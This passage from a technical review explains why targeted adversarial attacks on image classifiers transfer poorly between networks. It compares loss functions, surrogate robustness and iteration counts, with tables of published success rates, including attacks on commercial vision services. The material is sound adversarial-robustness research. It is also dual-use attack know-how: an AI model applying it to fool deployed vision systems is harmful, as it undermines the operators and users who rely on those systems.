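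In the toy surrogate, this starts at 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, compared with 2.2 for target C. The smallest L2 change that ties A with another class is 0.21, while the smallest that ties C with the leading classes is 0.90.

Reaching a chosen label also takes a larger change on a real network. On Inception v3, the L2 attack always succeeded, with an average change of 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a random target class and 2.22 for the least likely class. When the L∞ attack aimed at a random target class, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.006, or about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale. The iterative gradient-sign attack needed 0.01, or about 2.6, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked. It also failed on 1% of the images.

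The usual transfer budget of 16 is therefore about ten times the change needed to reach a random target class on the surrogate, so a smallest-change attack leaves nearly all of the budget unused.

### Why the closest image is a poor candidate for transfer

The closest successful image lies at the edge of the target region, where the surrogate's logit for the target class is barely above the next highest. In the toy surrogate, the closest input for target C makes all three logits equal, at about 0.42, so each class has a probability of one third. If a victim had the same weights but gave C a logit 0.1 lower, it would not label this input C. Setting κ = 1 increases the L2 change from 0.90 to 1.32 and raises C's logit to 1 above the other two, so the same victim would still label the input C.

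Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, call the two strategies minimum-distance and maximum-confidence attacks. A maximum-confidence attack uses the whole permitted distance to maximise the surrogate's confidence in the wrong label. Demontis et al. describe its advantage in transfer as widely acknowledged and for this reason use only maximum-confidence attacks, so their experiments don't test the advantage directly.

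Liu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks transferred better between five ImageNet networks when the changes to the images were larger. With root-mean-square changes below 2, the attack fooled the surrogate on every image, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. With changes of about 23, the other networks were correct on 5% to 39%. Averaged over the 20 surrogate-target pairs of different networks, the attack's success rate rose from 8% to 80%.

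The two sets of images came from separate runs, so they could differ in direction as well as size. Szegedy and colleagues varied the size alone by enlarging their smallest-change perturbations. This raised the error rate from 26.2% to 98% on a second network, which had a different design but was trained on the same half of the data. The original perturbations already pointed in a direction that worked on the second network, but they were too small to fool it on most images.

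*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of transfer in real computer-vision settings, concludes that transfer is closely related to the perturbation's L2 norm but not its L∞ norm. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' suggestion that momentum may help transfer partly by increasing the perturbation's L2 norm.

### The test of κ against transfer

Carlini and Wagner tested whether a stronger misclassification on one network makes transfer more likely. They trained two networks on MNIST, each on half the training data, and increased κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20 and then levelled off near 100%. At κ = 20, the surrogate gives the target digit at least 485 million times the probability of any other digit.

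They repeated the test with a victim trained by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. The transfer rate again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. The right κ therefore depends on the victim, which a transfer attacker can't examine. It also depends on the scale of the surrogate's logits, because doubling them all doubles every margin without changing any predicted label.

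The experiment doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of perturbation size, because the L2 attack has no fixed budget and a higher κ generally also means a larger perturbation. The conditions also favoured transfer, with ten classes and two networks of the same design. The result shows that a larger margin on the surrogate can make an attack transfer to another network, but it doesn't show how large a margin is possible within a budget of 16 on ImageNet, or whether that would be enough.

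### Smallest change or fixed budget

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as ways to solve one problem with two competing aims, a low attack loss and a small perturbation. Fixed-budget attacks minimise the loss within a limit on the perturbation's size, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. When λ is 0, Liu and colleagues' attack fits neither description, because the attacker controls the perturbation's size only indirectly.

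| | L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner | Liu and colleagues, λ = 0 | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | The label, and κ for Carlini–Wagner | Learning rate and iterations | ε and number of steps |
| Found by the attack | A small change that produces the label | A wrong label and a perturbation size | The strongest effect within ε |
| Iterations per image | 200,000 for Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 10 untargeted or 300 targeted in the 2026 benchmark |
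| Main use | Measuring robustness | Early transfer tests on ImageNet | Transfer within a common budget |

Cinà and colleagues measure computation in forward and backward passes, because some attacks do more work per iteration than others. If each iteration uses one forward and one backward pass, the full Carlini–Wagner search takes 400,000 passes per image, compared with 600 for a 300-step I-FGSM. Attackers can usually shorten the search, since Adam came within 5% of its final result by 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks were about ten times slower than the iterative gradient-sign attack, and that no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

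Researchers measure a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at one ε, and usually summarise a minimum-norm attack by its mean or median perturbation size. The perturbation sizes from a minimum-norm attack also give its success rate at any budget ε, which is the fraction of images whose perturbation is no larger than ε.

Minimum-norm attacks are useful for measuring the robustness of a model whose weights are available. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses them to plot how a model's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget ε grows, because the ranking of two models can change with ε. Its runs sometimes aim at a particular class, but only to guide the search. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the attacks are untargeted by the usual definition.

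Finding the smallest change that succeeds on the surrogate matters little for transfer, and papers need a common budget to compare methods. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) therefore states both the untargeted and the targeted problem with a preset L∞ budget, and uses cross-entropy on the target class for the targeted one. The Carlini–Wagner margin term is still useful because it can replace cross-entropy in a fixed-budget attack, without the distance term or the search over c.

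Larger perturbations solve much of the transfer problem for untargeted attacks, but not for targeted ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the root-mean-square change to about 31, the surrogate gave their targeted images the chosen label at least 97% of the time, but no other network did so for more than 5% of them. They used a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target class's lead grows, so stopping early at the edge of the target region can't easily explain the failure.

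## Why the chosen label usually fails to transfer

In 2016 Liu and colleagues published the first measurements of how rarely a chosen label transfers to another network. Researchers have since attributed the failure to the number of labels that count as success for each type of attack, the geometry of the models' decision regions, the features that models learn, and overfitting to the surrogate. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions, and several experiments help to distinguish them.

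### The first measurements

Liu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly, and manually assigned each a target class far in meaning from its true class. They attacked one network at a time with their optimisation-based method and tested the resulting images on the other four. The perturbations in both the untargeted and targeted runs had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. Each cell below shows the untargeted success rate followed by the targeted success rate, both in per cent.

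| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | 100 / 100 |

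On other networks, the untargeted attack succeeded 61% to 95% of the time and the targeted attack 0% to 4%, with 31 targeted successes in 2,000 trials overall. The optimiser always succeeded on the surrogate, but its targeted examples rarely transferred. The one-step targeted attack, which almost never produced the chosen label even on its own surrogate, succeeded on other networks 13 times in 2,000 trials with perturbations of about the same size. Few of the optimiser's failures were near misses, since the target class was among the victim's five highest-scoring classes in only 87 of its 2,000 trials.

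The targeted images often still fooled the victim, but without producing the label the attacker chose. When Liu and colleagues sent the targeted images built on VGG-16 to Clarifai.com, 57% received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 2% received labels close to the target. (The researchers judged both by eye, because the service uses its own set of labels.) Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found a similar gap on Google's Cloud Vision service with a much stronger attack built on four surrogates. The true class disappeared from the service's results for 51% of the images, and the target class appeared for 18%.

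Later attacks reach the target class far more often than Liu and colleagues' did, even from a single surrogate. An explanation of why the chosen label usually fails to transfer therefore has to allow for attackers making it transfer more often.

### One class against 999

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the chosen one. If the victim's errors were spread randomly over the wrong classes, the 2,000 trials would have produced at most about two targeted successes. The actual number is higher because the errors are far from random.

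Liu and colleagues built untargeted adversarial images on VGG-16 and measured how often two networks fooled by the same image gave it the same wrong label. Depending on the pair of networks, this happened for 13% to 40% of the images that fooled both. A little of the agreement arises because some labels are common outputs for every network. "Jigsaw puzzle" made up 15% of VGG-16's outputs and 12% of ResNet-50's, but if those outputs were independent, both networks would give that label only about 2% of the time. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 agreed on 23% of the images that fooled both.

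These percentages can be turned into counts and set beside the targeted results for the same surrogate.

| Victim | Untargeted images given VGG-16's wrong label, out of 100 | Targeted images given the target class, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 15 | 2 |
| ResNet-101 | 15 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 16 | 1 |

A wrong label transfers about ten times as often when the attack is free to settle on it as when the attacker picks it. The number of acceptable labels can't explain the difference, because both columns require the victim to give one particular label out of 1,000. In the untargeted column, the label is whichever one VGG-16's gradients led to, and it tends to be a class the photograph already resembled in some way. In the targeted column, the attacker picked a class the photograph did not resemble.

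Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) studied this agreement directly in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They distinguished the "same mistake", where the victim gives the surrogate's wrong label, from a "different mistake", where it gives another wrong label. Adversarial examples tended to cause the same mistake, and more often where untargeted transfer was stronger. Different mistakes still occurred between similar models, whatever the size of the perturbation. Each of the three datasets has ten classes, so two fooled models would agree one time in nine by guessing at random, and the rates don't carry over to ImageNet. However, the finding about perturbation size fits Liu and colleagues' experience that larger targeted perturbations brought no improvement.

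Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how much the choice of target class matters. They ranked all 1,000 classes by the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered photograph, then targeted classes progressively lower on the list. They compared the usual cross-entropy loss with a logit loss, which simply raises the target class's logit. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Logit |
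|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 52.8 |

Difficulty depends on which class is the target, not only on how many labels are acceptable. Every row has exactly one acceptable label, yet the logit attack loses 31 percentage points between the second-ranked class and the last, and the cross-entropy attack loses 65. Aiming at the second-ranked class is nearly an untargeted attack, because an untargeted attack would often have ended there anyway. Difficulty then rises steadily with distance from the classes the model already ranks highly. Carlini and Wagner had found the same order on the surrogate itself, where the least likely class needed more than twice the change that a random class did.

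Liu and colleagues chose targets far in meaning from the true class, so their rates of 0% to 4% probably come from the hard end of this scale. But rank can't explain rates that low, because a better attack reaches even the lowest-ranked class more than half the time.

### Shared boundaries and separate gradients

A model's decision region for a label is the set of images it gives that label. An untargeted attack transfers if the perturbation moves the image out of the true class's region on both models, while a targeted attack has to move it into the target class's region on both.

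Liu and colleagues found that the boundary of the true class's region is similar across models. In the plane they drew around their photograph of an anemone fish, the boundaries for all five networks lay close together. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this similarity in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* and found that the boundaries of different models are close in arbitrary directions, not just in adversarial ones. They also estimated that the adversarial examples around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. An untargeted attack can therefore leave the true class in many directions, a good number of which work on both models.

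This doesn't require the same class to lie on the other side for every model. The class seems to be the same across models close to the photograph but to differ further out. When the anemone fish image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first mislabelled it as "orange". At larger distances the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets. This is the geometric counterpart of the target-rank test, since nearby classes are more likely to be neighbours on every model.

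The directions in which the models are most sensitive are nearly at right angles to each other. Liu and colleagues computed each network's gradient on the same images and measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. To a first approximation, a cosine of 0.02 means that a small step along the surrogate's gradient changes the victim's loss only 2% as fast as an equal step along the victim's own gradient. This overlap is probably not due to chance, because two random directions in a space with 150,000 dimensions, the number of values in a color image 224 pixels square, typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative, and these would average out to nearly zero over many images.

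Untargeted attacks transfer between models with nearly orthogonal gradients, so near-orthogonality alone doesn't explain why targeted attacks fail to transfer, though it is often given as the reason. The five networks still classified 67% to 86% of the images correctly under random noise of the same size, so the untargeted attacks don't succeed just because their perturbations are large. A slight alignment between gradients is apparently enough to push an image out of a region whose edge is close on every side. It may not be enough to reach one particular region farther away, because errors in direction matter more there.

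Liu and colleagues also plotted the target class's region, using a perturbation built on four networks at once (all except ResNet-101) and a random direction at right angles to it. The target regions of the four surrogates lined up well. ResNet-101's target region had nearly the same centre but a much smaller area. The networks therefore shared a target region for this photograph, but an attacker had to aim accurately to hit it. The plot covers only one image, and it passes through a shared region because the perturbation was built on several surrogates. It shows that such a region can exist, but it doesn't show that an attack on a single surrogate would find it.

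Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that shared boundaries can't fully explain transfer, even for untargeted attacks. Iterative attacks built on DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 network 58.7% of the time, but attacks in the opposite direction succeeded only 15.9% of the time. If boundary similarity decided transfer, the two rates should be about equal, because similarity is the same in both directions. Shared regions can still matter under their account, but some surrogates' gradients lead to those regions more reliably than others' do.

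### A victim for the toy surrogate

The three-class toy surrogate has weights (1, 1, 0) for A, (1, 0, 1) for B and (0, −1, −1) for C. Suppose the attacker tries its adversarial examples on a victim with weights (1, 1, 0) for A, (1, 0, 0.8) for B and (0, −1, 1) for C. The two models have the same weights for A and nearly the same weights for B. For C, the weight on the third input has opposite signs, so increasing that input lowers C's score on the surrogate and raises it on the victim.

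| Input | Surrogate's logits for A, B, C | Surrogate's label | Victim's logits for A, B, C | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.5, 1.2, −0.7 | A | 1.5, 1.16, −0.3 | A |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.2: (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.1, 1.2, −0.7 | B | 1.1, 1.12, 0.1 | B |
| Aimed at C, ε = 0.6: (0.4, −0.1, −0.4) | 0.3, 0, 0.5 | C | 0.3, 0.08, −0.3 | A |

The untargeted input transfers, though only by 0.02, and the targeted input doesn't transfer. The attack lowered the second input by 0.6, which raised C's logit by 0.6 on both models. It also lowered the third input by 0.6, which raised C's logit by another 0.6 on the surrogate but lowered it by 0.6 on the victim, leaving the victim's logit for C at its original −0.3.

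With ε = 0.6, no perturbation could make this victim output C. Its logit for C starts 1.46 below its logit for B, and a perturbation can close at most 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32 of that gap. With ε = 0.8, the two models share a target region. For example, the input (0.2, −0.3, 0) gives both models logits of −0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, so both output C.

A gradient-sign attack on the surrogate with ε = 0.8 lowers all three inputs by the full 0.8 and arrives at (0.2, −0.3, −0.6). The surrogate's logit margin for C is 1.0 there, compared with 0.1 at the shared point, so the result is better by the attacker's only measure, but the victim labels it A. The attack missed the shared point, which was also within the budget, because nothing in the surrogate showed that the third input was unreliable.

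The weights in the example differ much more for C than for B, so the targeted attack fails by construction. The example shows how the same pair of models can produce both outcomes, but not how often this happens. Whether real networks disagree in this way about distant classes depends on the features they have learned.

### Brittle features and features of the target class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a precise meaning to the idea that a model relies on brittle patterns. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

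E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it rewards any feature that predicts the label.

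To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They slightly perturbed each image to push an ordinary network towards predicting a target class, then relabelled the image as that class. In one version they chose the target by a fixed rule, so every image from one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes in this dataset would do badly on normal photographs, because every shape was paired with a wrong label. Yet a new network trained on this dataset classified 43.7% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. With randomly chosen targets the figure was 63.3%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the target class in normal photographs.

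This could explain transfer, because models trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features on one model would reverse them on others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred best to the architectures that learned most from these images. Ilyas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them.

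An untargeted attack transfers if both models share some of the brittle features that support the true class, or if the perturbation strengthens another class that the victim confuses with it. A targeted attack must add enough evidence for one chosen class, in features the victim uses, to outweigh the true class's robust features, which a small perturbation leaves largely intact. Zhao and colleagues claim that targeted transfer relies on robust, semantic features, which many models learn and people can recognise. They base this on adversarial images made with no limit on the perturbation, in which shapes resembling the target class become visible.

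That evidence is suggestive at best, because an attack with no limit on perturbation size can draw the object, and one limited to 16 mostly can't. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images also count against the strong form of the claim. Their perturbations were targeted and small, yet networks other than the surrogate could learn about the target class from the patterns in them. However, those networks had trained on the perturbations themselves. A victim trained on normal photographs may give the same patterns little weight, or associate them with a different class. Waseda and colleagues similarly conclude that, in general, models make different mistakes because they use the same non-robust features in different ways.

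Researchers also disagree about how widely models share these features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features useful for ordinary supervised classification were of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by comparing pairs of images, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They call these features shortcuts specific to one way of training. If they are right, attacks built on an ordinary classifier should transfer especially poorly to a victim trained with a different objective.

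### Surrogates with a little robustness

If the feature explanation is right, changing what the surrogate has learned should change targeted transfer, even if the attack stays the same. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this with ResNet-50 networks trained to different levels of robustness. Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images with their correct labels, which discourages it from using features that such perturbations can reverse. The robustness parameter is the largest L2 change used in training, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A network trained at 0.1 is only slightly robust, since an attack with the usual budget of 16/255 can change a 224×224 image by an L2 distance of about 24.

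The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and each class was the target once. Every attack ran for 300 iterations with a budget of 16. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for the cross-entropy and logit losses, with one standard surrogate and two adversarially trained ones.

| Victim | Cross-entropy, standard | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 | Logit, standard | Logit, 0.1 | Logit, 1 |
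|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

With the cross-entropy loss, replacing the standard surrogate with a slightly robust one raised targeted success on VGG16 from 9.6% to 59.4%. The attack, the budget and the surrogate's architecture were the same, so the difference must come from what the surrogate had learned. The last two victims are transformers, and CLIP was also trained on a different task, matching images with written descriptions. A standard classifier was nearly useless for attacking CLIP, as Li and colleagues' work would suggest. With the logit loss, attacks made on a surrogate with a robustness parameter of 1 reached the target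 class on CLIP about a quarter of the time.

Springer and colleagues then measured how much the networks' features overlap. As features, they used the outputs of the penultimate layer, from which the last layer computes the logits. They perturbed each of 990 photographs until the surrogate's features for it resembled those for one of 10 target photographs. They then ran both images through a victim network and measured the cosine similarity between the victim's features for them. If the surrogate and the victim used the same features, the victim's features for the two images would also be similar.

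| Victim | Standard surrogate | Robustness 0.1 | Robustness 0.5 | Robustness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.333 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.539 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.086 |

The figures are best compared within a row, since even unrelated photographs may have fairly similar features on some networks. In every row, the figures rise with a little robustness and fall again with a lot. Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks share few features, and that when the chosen label does transfer from a standard surrogate, it is because of a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. A slightly robust network shares features with every victim they tested.

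Success falls at the end of each row, where the surrogate is most robust, which is evidence that targeted transfer depends on more than robust features. Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary victims rely on, so an attack on it leaves those features alone. Consistent with this explanation, attacks built on standard surrogates failed to transfer to adversarially trained victims, and success against those victims rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Transfer seems to depend on how many of the victim's features the surrogate shares, whether or not those features are robust. All of these surrogates were ResNet-50s, so the best amount of robustness could differ for other architectures.

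*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that untargeted attacks benefit only slightly from such a surrogate. The benefit peaks at a robustness parameter of about 1/16 and declines at higher values. This is consistent with the view that untargeted attacks can succeed using the few features that standard models share, but they also start from higher success rates and have less room to improve.

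*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested only untargeted attacks, so its results on robust surrogates are not evidence about targeted ones. It compared four surrogate architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. With a budget of 16, it measured how many adversarial images the victims still classified correctly, so lower figures mean stronger transfer. Each figure is an average over four surrogates and eight victims.

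| Surrogates | Standard victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates did better against both groups, by 6 percentage points against standard victims and 35 against adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues present it as a paradox that a defence makes models better surrogates. But one would expect this from Springer and colleagues' account of shared features, including the much larger gain when surrogate and victim are trained in the same kind of way. For targeted attacks, the 2021 experiments are still the more direct evidence.

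### Fitting the details of one model

Overfitting to the surrogate is a separate explanation. Even if the two models share enough features of the target class for the label to transfer, the attack's search may build the perturbation mostly from features that only the surrogate has. The toy attack with ε = 0.8 failed in this way.

A targeted attack can easily overfit the surrogate. The usual perturbation budget is about ten times what the attacker needs to reach a random class on the surrogate, so a very large number of perturbations would succeed there. The optimiser takes whichever steps raise the surrogate's score fastest, and it has no information about which of these perturbations would also work on another model. Dong and colleagues compare running an attack to training a model, and by that comparison Liu and colleagues' targeted results would count as severe overfitting.

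Kurakin and colleagues found that their iterative attacks transferred less well than their one-step attacks, and suggested that methods that are stronger on the model they attack directly might transfer less well to others. The success of momentum in untargeted attacks shows that this pattern is at most a tendency of simple methods.

Wu and colleagues found that iterative untargeted attacks can overfit to a family of architectures. Attacks built on VGG-13 fooled VGG-16 on 90.7% of images but fooled ResNets and DenseNets on only 11% to 27%. The one-step attack fooled VGG-16 less often, at 58.8%, but fooled the ResNets and DenseNets more often, at 14% to 36%, so the extra steps had helped only within the VGG family. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the surrogate's loss, which is rough at small scales, so the gradient at a single point reflects local bumps that other models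 don't have.

If overfitting is a real cause, an attacker should be able to improve targeted transfer without changing the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues got substantial targeted transfer just by randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation. The attack could then no longer depend on details that vanish when the image shifts slightly. Momentum alone made little difference. Attacking several surrogates at once works for a related reason. A feature that only one of them uses contributes less to the total.

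Springer and colleagues' results show that overfitting isn't the only cause. Their attacks already included random resizing and momentum, yet a standard surrogate with cross-entropy loss reached the target class on VGG16 for only 9.6% of images. Using a slightly robust surrogate multiplied that rate by six, and changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to logit, multiplied it by four. Part of the early failure therefore came from how researchers ran the attack, often stopping after 20 iterations or fewer. Stopping early can't be the main fault in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because they ran the optimiser for 100 iterations and report that the loss had levelled off by then. The gradient of their cross-entropy loss may have become too small for the optimiser to make further progress.

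## The loss function and the number of iterations

Most targeted attacks until 2020, including that of Liu and colleagues, minimised the cross-entropy on the target class. Targeted transfer improves greatly when the attack uses a different loss and runs for longer, even with the same surrogate. The size of the gradient alone can't explain this gain, though most papers attribute the gain to it.

### A gradient that shrinks as the attack succeeds

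In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy on target class t is

loss(x, t) = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and its derivative with respect to the target logit is p_t − 1. At the start of an attack on an unlikely class, p_t is close to 0 and the derivative is close to −1. When p_t reaches 0.99, the derivative is −0.01. If the target class leads a single rival by 10, it is about −0.00005. An iterative attack gets this far quickly.

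An untargeted attack doesn't have this problem, because it raises the cross-entropy on the true class, and the derivative, p_y − 1, grows in magnitude as p_y falls.

The alternative is to drop the softmax and maximise the target logit itself:

logit loss = −z_t

The derivative of the logit loss with respect to z_t is always −1. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compared this loss with cross-entropy and concluded that attacks based on the logit loss can push the logit output past a limit that attacks based on cross-entropy can't exceed.

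### The Poincaré distance and the triplet term

*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) connected the shrinking gradient with poor targeted transfer. With momentum, each update follows a running total of gradients, so if the early gradients are large and the new ones are small, the new ones barely change the update's direction. Li and colleagues called this "noise curing" and looked for a loss whose gradient grows as the image approaches the target.

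They found one in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic geometry. All its points lie inside a sphere of radius 1, and distances grow without limit towards the surface. The distance between two points u and v is

d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

The attack sets u to the logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v to a vector with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. This v would lie on the surface, infinitely far from every point inside, so Li and colleagues subtract 0.0001 from the 1.

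They also wanted the image to move away from its true class y, and added a triplet loss for this purpose:

triplet loss = max( D_t − D_y + γ, 0 ), where D_i = 1 − |z_i| / ‖z‖_2

The triplet loss has a margin γ of 0.007 and a weight of 0.01 in the total loss. It becomes zero once |z_t| exceeds |z_y| by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector, which probably happens on the surrogate early in the attack.

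In their main test, they attacked five ImageNet networks at once for 20 iterations and tried the images on a sixth. Averaged over six choices of victim, an attack with random resizing reached the target class 29.1% of the time with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with the triplet loss added. On the surrogates, whose weights the attacker had, success rose from 81.2% to 88.2%, so the cross-entropy attack still failed on almost a fifth of the images after 20 iterations.

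### The logit loss at 20, 100 and 300 iterations

Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy, the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss and the logit loss on the usual 1,000 images with a budget of 16. Every attack used momentum, random resizing and slight gradient smoothing. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré plus triplet | Logit |
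|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
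| VGG-16 → Inception-v3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 percentage points after 20 iterations and by 29.9 after 300. Most of the gain comes between 20 and 100 iterations. After 100, cross-entropy improves little and the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss hardly at all, while the logit loss keeps improving.

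With Inception-v3 as the victim, even the best combination still succeeds on fewer than one image in ten. VGG-16 is nearly useless as a surrogate with cross-entropy, however long the attack runs, and the logit loss raises its success on DenseNet-121 only to 13.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because they have skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. They suspect that attacks transfer poorly to Inception-v3 because of its complex design, which includes convolutions of several sizes and two auxiliary classifiers.

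Each step changes a pixel value by 2, so eight steps in one direction reach the perturbation limit. After that, extra iterations can only rearrange the perturbation within the limit, and most of the gain in transfer comes from this rearrangement.

### Why 20 iterations gave misleading comparisons

Researchers took the iteration counts for targeted attacks from untargeted ones, which converge much faster. A comparison after 20 iterations mostly shows which loss improves fastest at first, and the ranking can change later. When Zhao and colleagues ran an ensemble test similar to Li and colleagues', the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss beat cross-entropy by about five points after 20 iterations but trailed it by about three after 100.

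An attacker also has little reason to stop so soon, since the 300 iterations took only about three seconds per image on a single graphics card. Most later papers use 300 iterations, and Wang and colleagues treat that number as part of the logit attack in their 2026 review.

The old preference for short attacks also came from the finding that iterative attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this finding for untargeted attacks, keeping the step size fixed instead of shrinking it as the number of steps grew. More iterations then improved transfer, and plain I-FGSM eventually overtook FGSM.

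### Size and direction

Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the logit loss by its constant gradient, which lets the attack keep improving. However, the attack takes the sign of each gradient, which is the same for a large gradient and a small one pointing the same way. Some algebra separates the two properties. For each competing class i ≠ t, let

w_i = p_i / (1 − p_t)

These weights add up to one, and they depend only on the competitors' logits. The gradients of the two losses are then

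cross-entropy: −(1 − p_t) [ ∇z_t − Σ_{i≠t} w_i ∇z_i ]

logit: −∇z_t

This follows from the formulas above, not from an experiment. The sign step and the normalisation in Dong and colleagues' momentum both discard the vanishing factor (1 − p_t). The gradients of the two losses then differ only in direction, because cross-entropy also lowers the logits of competing classes, the strongest most of all, while the logit loss ignores them.

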